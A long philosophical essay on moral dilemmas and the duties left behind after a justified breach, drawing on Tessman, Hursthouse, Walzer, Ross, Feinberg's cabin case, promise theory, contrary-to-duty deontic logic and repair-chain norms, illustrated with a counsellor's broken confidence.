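Lisa Tessman's argument that moral dilemmas exist does not depend on anyone's feelings. In *Moral Failure* (2015), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she distinguishes negotiable from non-negotiable moral requirements. A requirement is negotiable if some other good can adequately compensate for breaking it. It is non-negotiable if breaking it imposes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit can counterbalance. Tessman argues that two non-negotiable requirements can conflict, and that the agent will then fail morally whatever she does.

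A trivial promise and the counsellor's office rule are clearly negotiable. Sophie's duty to protect each of her children is plausibly non-negotiable, because one child's survival does not make up for the other's death. Plato's borrower has nothing to feel guilty about, because the owner can have his weapons back later, but Sophie may have reason to feel guilty. Marcus's argument needed a way to separate these cases, and Tessman's distinction provides one.

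A non-negotiable requirement differs from a norm at the top of a strict ranking. A strict ranking determines which norm to break, and following it excuses the breach. Tessman's requirements allow no such excuse. Sophie should still choose, because both children will be killed if she refuses, but on Tessman's view her choice is a failure even though it was the least bad option. This view changes how she should judge her action afterwards, but not what she should do.

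A loss that nobody should have to bear is not clearly a failure of the person who could not prevent it. An avalanche can cause such a loss, and nobody has failed morally if there was no way to stop it. Sophie's position is different because she could have saved either child, but she could not have saved both. An opponent of Tessman's view can agree that nothing compensates for the death and still attribute all the wrongdoing to the guard. Tessman's distinction therefore explains well why Sophie's loss remains even if she chose as well as she could, but we would need a further argument to show that the loss was her failure. Donagan would also deny that absolute requirements can conflict, since he built exceptions into each of them.

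### A marred life

Virtue ethics starts from the question of what a person of good character would do. Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) considers such a person in a tragic dilemma, where every option is terrible. She does not choose callously or lightly, and she acts with great pain. Even if her decision is right, nobody would call what she did a good deed. Hursthouse thinks that she can avoid acting wrongly, but that what she has done will mar her life. This damage to her life is a remainder distinct from both her feelings and any wrongdoing.

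Hursthouse's view fits Sophie better than a verdict of guilty does. In Styron's novel, she survives the camp and eventually kills herself. We can say that the choice ruined her life without saying that she should have chosen differently or deserved to suffer. The view also explains why reassurance helps so little. It may be true that Sophie did nothing wrong, but telling her so only rebuts an accusation, and her life would still be marred if nobody had accused her.

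A defender of dilemmas may reply that Hursthouse has left out the agent's responsibility. Bill's life may be marred too, though he only drove through a village. By contrast, an entry in Greenspan's moral record is about what the agent did, not only about her misfortune. But calling something a bad entry in a moral record sounds very much like calling it a wrong, so Greenspan's idea also needs an independent argument.

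### Dirty hands

Michael Walzer's 1973 essay on political action discusses an agent who, unlike Sophie, can say which option is better. A politician learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city. The police have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks this could be the right thing to do, and that the politician would still be guilty of a moral wrong. In Walzer's view, a good politician would know this and feel guilty.

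If Walzer is right, guilt can be fitting after the best available choice even when one requirement clearly prevails. This is a stronger claim than defenders of dilemmas usually make, since such a case is not a genuine dilemma. It also seems more plausible for Walzer's politician than for Plato's borrower, who delays returning some property. The politician has a man tortured, and the people in the apartment buildings receive all the benefit.

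Walzer's case supports two different thoughts about guilt. One is about the kind of leader we want. Marcus wrote similarly in 1996 that we want people in public life who are moved by such feelings to try to avoid these conflicts, but who are still willing to take the moral risk of entering politics. A politician who finds torture easy to order will probably order it too often. That is an excellent reason to prefer leaders prone to guilt, but it would apply equally if their guilt were mistaken but useful.

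The prisoner can complain that the politician did something to him that nobody should do to anyone, and saving the residents does not answer that complaint. If an agent can wrong someone in this way while doing what he ought to do, all things considered, then guilt towards that person may be fitting without implying that the agent should have acted differently. This would make sense of Walzer's view, but it gives "wrong" two meanings, wronging a person and doing what one ought not to do, all things considered, and the argument from moral remainders requires the second.

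### What people feel and expect

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues call a trade-off tragic if it sets one sacred value against another, such as one child's life against another's, and taboo if it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money. In experiments they published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick child and either saving a second child or saving the hospital money. They thought better of him if he agonised over which child to save, but worse of him if he hesitated between the child and the money, even if he ended up saving the child.

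These results fit the idea that people treat struggling over a decision as a sign of what someone values. An administrator who quickly picks one of two children seems not to see what the other child loses, and one who hesitates between money and a life seems to be putting a price on the life. The same expectation may explain our reaction to a Sophie who feels nothing. But the participants judged how the administrator reached his decision, so their approval does not show that he should have felt guilty afterwards.

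Evidence about the agents' own suffering has similar limits. Tuvida's *Beyond Moral Regret* cites work in clinical psychology, neuroscience and behavioural economics as showing that treating a tragic choice as a calculation for a single agent makes moral regret worse. He also finds three common ways of coping inadequate on their own: denying that tragic dilemmas exist, handing the choice to someone else, and accepting total responsibility. If he is right, a counsellor who adds up violation costs by herself may feel worse afterwards than one who talks the case through. That would matter for training counsellors, but it would not show whether she had anything to feel guilty about.

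Szigeti, in *Sentimentalism and Moral Dilemmas*, explains why no description of people's feelings can settle the question. Most theories of emotion hold that emotions represent the world, so they can also misrepresent it. Suppose researchers found that people in Sophie's position feel something measurably different from ordinary guilt. Opponents of dilemmas would say that these people feel regret, which is fitting. Defenders could say that guilt would have been fitting but that shock had distorted it. If researchers instead found real guilt, opponents could treat it as an error, like an optical illusion that persists after one has measured the lines.

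McConnell once suggested that agents in apparent dilemmas typically have doubts and seek moral advice, which would set them apart from people who feel guilty about an ordinary wrong. Szigeti is not convinced that doubt is typical of dilemmas, and Williams's Agamemnon is a counterexample, because he has no doubt about what he did.

Evidence can still make a feeling more or less trustworthy as a guide. Many moral psychologists think that moral emotions are largely automatic and that evolution favoured them because they promote social harmony. If so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are likely to feel at least somewhat bad whenever they do something that is normally wrong, even when it is justified. The host would feel guilty about the second twin even if dining with the first was entirely right, so her guilt is very weak evidence about whether it was.

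Szigeti thinks this is a serious problem for sentimentalism, the view that moral evaluation is grounded in human sentiment. A sentimentalist cannot count every feeling of guilt as correct, because then the man with the Cuban sandwich would be doing wrong. But if she has to know whether Sophie did wrong before she can tell whether guilt is the right feeling, then the feeling cannot determine whether Sophie did wrong.

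## What duties does the broken norm leave behind?

Someone who misses an appointment to help accident victims has done what she ought to have done, but her friend is still waiting for her. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, wrote that a person who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and has a duty "to make up somehow to the promisee". This residual duty is easier to accept than guilt, because we can think she should ring her friend and explain without thinking she did anything wrong.

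Ross did not say where this duty comes from, and it is hard to place on his own list of duties. He describes duties of reparation as "resting on a previous wrongful act", but missing the appointment was not wrongful. A few pages later he bases reparation on inflicting an injury, which a person can do without acting wrongly. That would cover a friend who waited in the rain, but not one who forgot the appointment herself and stayed at home. Duties of fidelity, which rest on promises, could cover both friends if such duties continue in some form after the breach. The duty to make it up to the friend may therefore be a new duty that arises from the harm, or it may be what remains of the duty to keep the promise.

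### What the counsellor owes the client

Suppose the counsellor warned the brother and was right to do so. There are five candidates for what she owes the client:

- To explain. She promised to ask him first. It is too late for that, but she can tell him what she said to his brother and why, once this no longer puts the brother in danger.
- To apologise. She can't honestly say that she should have stayed silent. She can say that he had a claim to her silence and that she did not honour it.
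- To compensate. He may no longer trust her, and she could return his fee or help him find another counsellor. It is hard to believe that she owes him anything for trouble with the police, since his own threat caused it.
- To fulfil the norm late or in part. She cannot take back the warning, but she can keep the rest of his secrets and ask him before she tells anyone else.
- To prevent a repetition. She can tell future clients, before they confide in her, that she will not keep a threat secret.

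She might also owe her employer a note about contacting an outsider while the office was closed. One of these duties can end while others remain. If the client says that he never wants to hear from her again, she may no longer have to explain, but she must still keep his other secrets.

### The cabin and the dock

In the 1970s the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson drew a distinction that helps explain how someone can owe a debt without having acted wrongly. To infringe a right is to act against it, whether or not doing so is wrong, and to violate a right is to infringe it wrongly. On this account, the counsellor infringed the client's right to be asked first but did not violate it.

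Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, gives the standard example. A hiker caught in a blizzard smashes the window of a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone agrees that she may do this and should pay him for the damage. Feinberg argues that the debt makes sense only if she infringed a right of his. Otherwise he might deserve her sympathy or a present, but she could hardly have a duty to compensate him.

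The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) decided a real case. The steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth in November 1905 when a storm made leaving unsafe. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves drove it against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but upheld an award of $500, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owners' expense. Two judges dissented, arguing that anyone who builds a dock and does business with ships takes on the risk of storms.

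The court added that the dock's owners could not have recovered anything if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock. The damage could have been just as bad in that case, so causing damage was not enough to create the debt. But this doesn't prove that the debt came from infringing a right, because the shipowner also gained by saving its ship, and perhaps anyone who benefits at another person's expense should pay for it.

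We can separate these explanations by imagining a rescuer who gains nothing. Suppose the hiker is warm in her own tent and breaks into the cabin only to save a stranger. If the debt arises from the benefit, only the stranger owes the owner anything, but if it arises from the infringement, the hiker owes him something too. Many people would say the stranger should pay, though few would think the hiker could leave without even a note. The counsellor's case is clearer. The brother got all the benefit of the warning, yet nobody would expect him to apologise to the client, who meant to hurt him. If anyone owes the client an apology, it is the counsellor, because she made the promise.

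One could write an exception into the owner's right, as Donagan did with moral rules, and so avoid saying that the hiker infringes it. The owner would then have a right that people stay out of his cabin unless they need it to survive, and that they pay him if they use it. A hiker who needs the cabin and pays would give him everything he is entitled to. This gets the payment right, but only because the exception happens to include it, whereas Feinberg can explain why payment is owed.

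### Keeping a promise late

Someone who breaks a promise can sometimes still do something close to what she promised. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind offer a theory of when she must. They argue that every valid promise has a point, which is a reason to do the promised act for the promisee's sake. This reason exists independently of the promise, and the promisor communicates it when she promises. Promising strengthens the reason and turns it into a duty. If she then fails to keep the promise, she has a duty to do the next best thing only if the reason survives and still favours something she can do.

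For example, a father promises his children that he will stop smoking, then has a few cigarettes at a party. He owes them an apology, and he must still not smoke the next day, because the promise was meant to protect his lungs. Someone who promised to be faithful to her partner and ruined the relationship with an affair owes an apology and perhaps reparation. She need not stay celibate after they separate, because the promise was for the sake of a relationship that is now over.

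The duty to do the next best thing does not depend on fault. In another of their examples, Norah has promised to return Oscar's book by Saturday, but Helen steals it from Norah's room on Friday. If Helen gives the book to Oscar, Norah has nothing left to do, but if Helen brings it back to Norah on Sunday, Norah must take it to Oscar then. The legal philosopher John Gardner called this kind of later duty "a rational echo" of the original one.

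The counsellor's remaining duties therefore depend on the point of her promise. If she and the client both understood that the promise would let him speak freely and control who heard about his life, she still has that reason to guard his other secrets and to tell him what she disclosed. If the point was to help him attack his brother undisturbed, then on Riedener and Schwind's view the promise never bound her, and she owes him nothing because of it.

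Riedener and Schwind treat conflicting promises in much the same way. Ottoline promises her bicycle to Bertrand and then to Ludwig. She ought to give it to Bertrand, but she might have to offer Ludwig her unicycle if she has nothing better to give him. The host who promised dinner to both twins can offer a better substitute by inviting the disappointed twin for the following evening. Their view implies that the host faces a tie only if she made both promises at the same time, because otherwise the earlier one takes priority.

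### Making conflicts rarer

The duty Marcus describes, to arrange life and institutions so that conflicts arise less often, has a different basis. She thought that if people can obey all their rules only in some other possible world, they ought to bring the actual world closer to it. This duty is second-order because it concerns how people should manage their other duties.

The counsellor could tell clients at their first meeting which threats she will report, and her office could set up a night-time emergency phone line. With both in place, she might have warned the brother without breaking any of her norms.

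But she had just as much reason to do this before the client walked in, and a counsellor who has never faced a conflict has as much reason too. A breach may show her what to change, and it leaves her less excuse for changing nothing, but it does not create the duty. Unlike the explanation, this is not something she owes to the client in particular. Marcus's duty is therefore a residual duty only in a loose sense. It also has limits, because a counsellor could avoid nearly all such conflicts by refusing to hear secrets, but then the client would never have told her about his brother.

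### Decency or debt?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two explanations of why people make amends that do not require any part of the old duty to survive. Simon Blackburn observes that people make things up to one another even without a moral conflict. A coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda will probably still talk to Belinda, encourage her and give her tips for improving, out of basic decency. McConnell argues that apologising or explaining after a justified breach promotes important moral values, even though the agent did no wrong. Promoting those values could be the basis for a new duty.

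Blackburn's example shows that a person can have reason to make up for a disappointment without having broken a norm, but it is less convincing as an account of broken promises. The coach would be unkind to go home without a word, but Belinda isn't owed a conversation in the way that the friend in the café is owed an explanation.

The friend may be more disappointed than Belinda, so a fair test has to keep the disappointment the same. Suppose two people wait equally long for the same woman. She had promised to meet one, while the other misread a message and wrongly thought she had promised. A decent person would be kind to both. If she owes an explanation only to the one she promised, the duty depends on the promise as well as the disappointment.

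McConnell could accept this result. A new duty may arise because someone broke her word, just as speeding creates a duty to pay a fine, which is not a leftover part of the duty to drive slowly. We learn more by asking what each residual duty is for. When Norah delivers the book on Sunday, she does it for the same reason that she had to deliver it on Saturday, so late performance looks like the old duty. An apology looks newer, because there was nothing to apologise for until the breach. Compensation falls between them, since it gives back part of what the norm protected. A single explanation probably won't cover all five duties.

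Whichever explanation is right, residual duties are poor evidence for genuine dilemmas. The hiker still has to pay for the owner's furniture, even though her need to survive clearly overrode his claim to it. Similarly, the host may owe the second twin an explanation without having violated an all-things-considered obligation.

### Obligations that begin with a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force because someone has broken another obligation. Standard deontic logic has great trouble with such obligations, as Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with four sentences:

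1. A man ought to go to his neighbours' assistance.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them that he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But in standard deontic logic they are either inconsistent or logically dependent (van der Torre and Tan 2000, *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*). Let A mean that he goes and T that he tells them. The first sentence is OA. Suppose we write the second as O(A → T) and the third as ¬A → O¬T.

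- From OA and O(A → T), he ought to tell them: OT.
- From ¬A and ¬A → O¬T, he ought not to tell them: O¬T.

These conclusions contradict deontic consistency. We could instead write the second sentence as A → OT, but then it follows from the fourth, because an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. Or we could write the third as O(¬A → ¬T), but then it follows from the first by inheritance, because if he goes, "if he does not go, he does not tell them" is automatically true.

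In James Forrester's simpler "gentle murder" case (1984), Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith kills Jones, so he ought to kill him gently. Killing him gently entails killing him, so by inheritance Smith ought to kill Jones, which contradicts his obligation not to. Chellas's conflict-tolerant logic removes the contradiction but keeps the conclusion that Smith ought to kill Jones. It therefore represents Smith as facing a dilemma, although he could have met all his obligations by not killing Jones.

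Van der Torre and Tan survey several solutions. Goble gave up inheritance. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that the obligation concerns a feature of the event, so the killing ought to be gentle, but it doesn't follow that there ought to be a killing. Other logicians write O(A|B) for "A ought to be done given B", which limits the duty of gentleness to situations where Smith kills Jones.

That notation is not enough by itself, because people also need to apply general obligations to particular situations. If Smith ought not to kill Jones, then he ought not to kill him in the morning either. The following argument seems to use the same kind of reasoning:

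1. Smith ought not to kill Jones.
2. So he ought not to kill him gently (by inheritance).
3. So, given that he kills him, he ought not to do it gently (applying line 2 to a particular situation).

Line 3 conflicts with the duty of gentleness. It is also perverse, because Smith could comply with it only by killing Jones brutally, which would break line 1. Van der Torre and Tan block the argument by requiring a reasoner to apply obligations to particular situations, and combine them, before she draws weaker conclusions from them. Line 2 is a weaker conclusion, so she can't use it to derive line 3. Nor can she apply line 1 directly to the situation in which Smith kills Jones, since he can no longer comply with it there. The same restriction blocks the proof of deontic explosion that weakens one of two conflicting obligations and then combines the result with the other.

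Smith acts wrongly, but the counsellor did not. If a logic allowed contrary-to-duty obligations to arise only from breaching an all-things-considered obligation, Smith would have a duty to murder gently, but the counsellor would have no duty to her client. Her residual duties must therefore arise from breaking an overridden norm. She also has a duty, rather like Smith's duty of gentleness, to tell the brother no more than he needs to protect himself. This duty applies while she is breaking the confidence, and she cannot make up for neglecting it by explaining herself to the client later.

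### Repair chains

In 2006, Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo developed a notation for norms with fallbacks. The chain *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c* means that *a* is obligatory. If the agent fails to do *a*, *b* becomes obligatory as a repair, and if she also fails to do *b*, *c* becomes obligatory.

Suppose there is no threat to anyone, and a counsellor's office has this rule:

keep the client's secret ⊗ tell him within a week that you disclosed it ⊗ return his fees

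| What the counsellor does | Obligations that come into force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the secret | keep it | no breach |
| Gossips, then tells the client within a week | keep it, tell him | breach repaired |
| Gossips, does not tell him, returns his fees | keep it, tell him, return the fees | breach repaired by the last resort |
| Gossips and does neither | keep it, tell him, return the fees | breach unrepaired |

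A chain is different from an obligation to do any one of the three things. Under such an obligation, a counsellor could gossip and return the fees without breaking any norm. In the chain, she has still broken a norm, and returning the fees repairs the breach. Feinberg's hiker likewise infringes the owner's right and pays for it, unlike a hiker who uses the cabin under an agreement to pay for whatever she takes.

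Governatori and Rotolo also allow a reasoner to combine norms. If one rule is *a* ⊗ *b* and another requires *c* when both *a* and *b* have failed, the reasoner can derive *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c*. Combining norms is useful for contracts, which often put duties and penalties in separate clauses.

Chains suit penalties better than apologies. A penalty for late payment takes over when the payment is missed, but the counsellor owes the client both an explanation and continued discretion, and fulfilling one duty does not release her from the other. A single link can hold both duties, but only by treating them as one.

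The threat to the brother causes a more serious problem. In the defeasible logics that Governatori and others built on these chains, the second link comes into force only if the logic can derive the first obligation and the facts show that the agent failed to meet it. When the client threatens his brother, the duty to warn defeats the duty to keep the secret, so the first link is not an obligation and the second, the duty to explain, never comes into force. Under these logics, a counsellor who gossips owes the client an explanation but one who breaks her promise to protect somebody does not, a result Ross would have rejected.

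The obvious remedy is to add a rule that depends only on the facts, such as "if you promised a client silence and then told someone, tell the client what you disclosed". This gives the right answer, but the duty now comes from a rule that somebody had to write for the purpose. Formally, it is a new duty of the kind McConnell's explanation suggests.

### Where the duty has to be added

None of the methods for choosing the least bad action creates, by itself, a duty to explain or apologise. That duty has to come from an added rule, and the methods differ in how much information about the broken promise they keep for the rule to use.

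| Method | What is left of the promise after the warning | What an added rule must do |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority and rulebooks | a violation of n3 in the vector | attach a duty to that violation |
| Violation costs | part of the total cost | make the breach trigger a further norm |
| Defeasible logic | a losing rule, but no obligation | start from the promise and the disclosure |
| Default logic with a ranking | a blocked rule, with nothing in the extension | start from the promise and the disclosure |
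| Argumentation | a defeated argument and whatever defeated it | specify which defeats leave duties |
| Logics that keep prima facie obligations in force | an unmet obligation | specify what repairs the breach |

The total cost of an action may not even show which norms the agent broke. With weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, a total of 6 could mean that the counsellor broke n2, n3 and n4, or that she broke n1 and n4. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, every total corresponds to exactly one set of norms. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's framework, the losing norm stays in force and each violation can be checked separately, so there is no need to infer the violations from the total. Since one norm can refer to another, a designer could add "if you are forbidden to tell and you tell, explain yourself to the client". Breaking both norms gives a higher total than breaking only the first, whatever their positive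 weights, so a counsellor who has told the brother does better to explain.

But adding the residual duty to the sum can distort the original choice. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the violations total 7 for the warning and 8 for silence. If the duty to explain has a weight of 2 and the client has left no address, the total for the warning rises to 9, so the counsellor ought to stay silent merely because she could not explain herself afterwards. A designer could balance this by adding a duty to explain to the brother if she stays silent, but it would be simpler to leave residual duties out of the first decision and consider them once she has acted.

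In default logic, as Piazza and Sabatini define it, an extension contains only the initial facts, the conclusions of the rules the reasoner applied, and what follows from them, so a blocked rule adds nothing. If no ranking resolves the conflict, the losing duty may still appear in another extension, as the host's duty to dine with the second twin does when he dines with the first. The counsellor's ranking leaves only one extension, in which she warns the brother, so no extension contains her duty to keep her promise.

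An argumentation graph preserves more, because it shows what defeated each argument. Suppose a caretaker opens the office in time for the counsellor to warn the brother from there. A fact then defeats her argument from the office rule, while a stronger norm defeats her argument from the promise. A sensible rule would attach residual duties only to arguments defeated by a stronger norm, so she would owe the client an explanation and her employer nothing. The rule would need refining if the client had told her to forget the promise whenever he sounded serious. His instruction would also defeat the argument from the promise, but by releasing her from it, so he would have little ground for complaint.

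An added rule has the least to apply to under the disjunctive account, because a host who dines with one twin has no breach to repair. A defender of the account who thinks the host should telephone the second twin the next morning must base that duty on the separate prima facie obligations that Brink can still accept.
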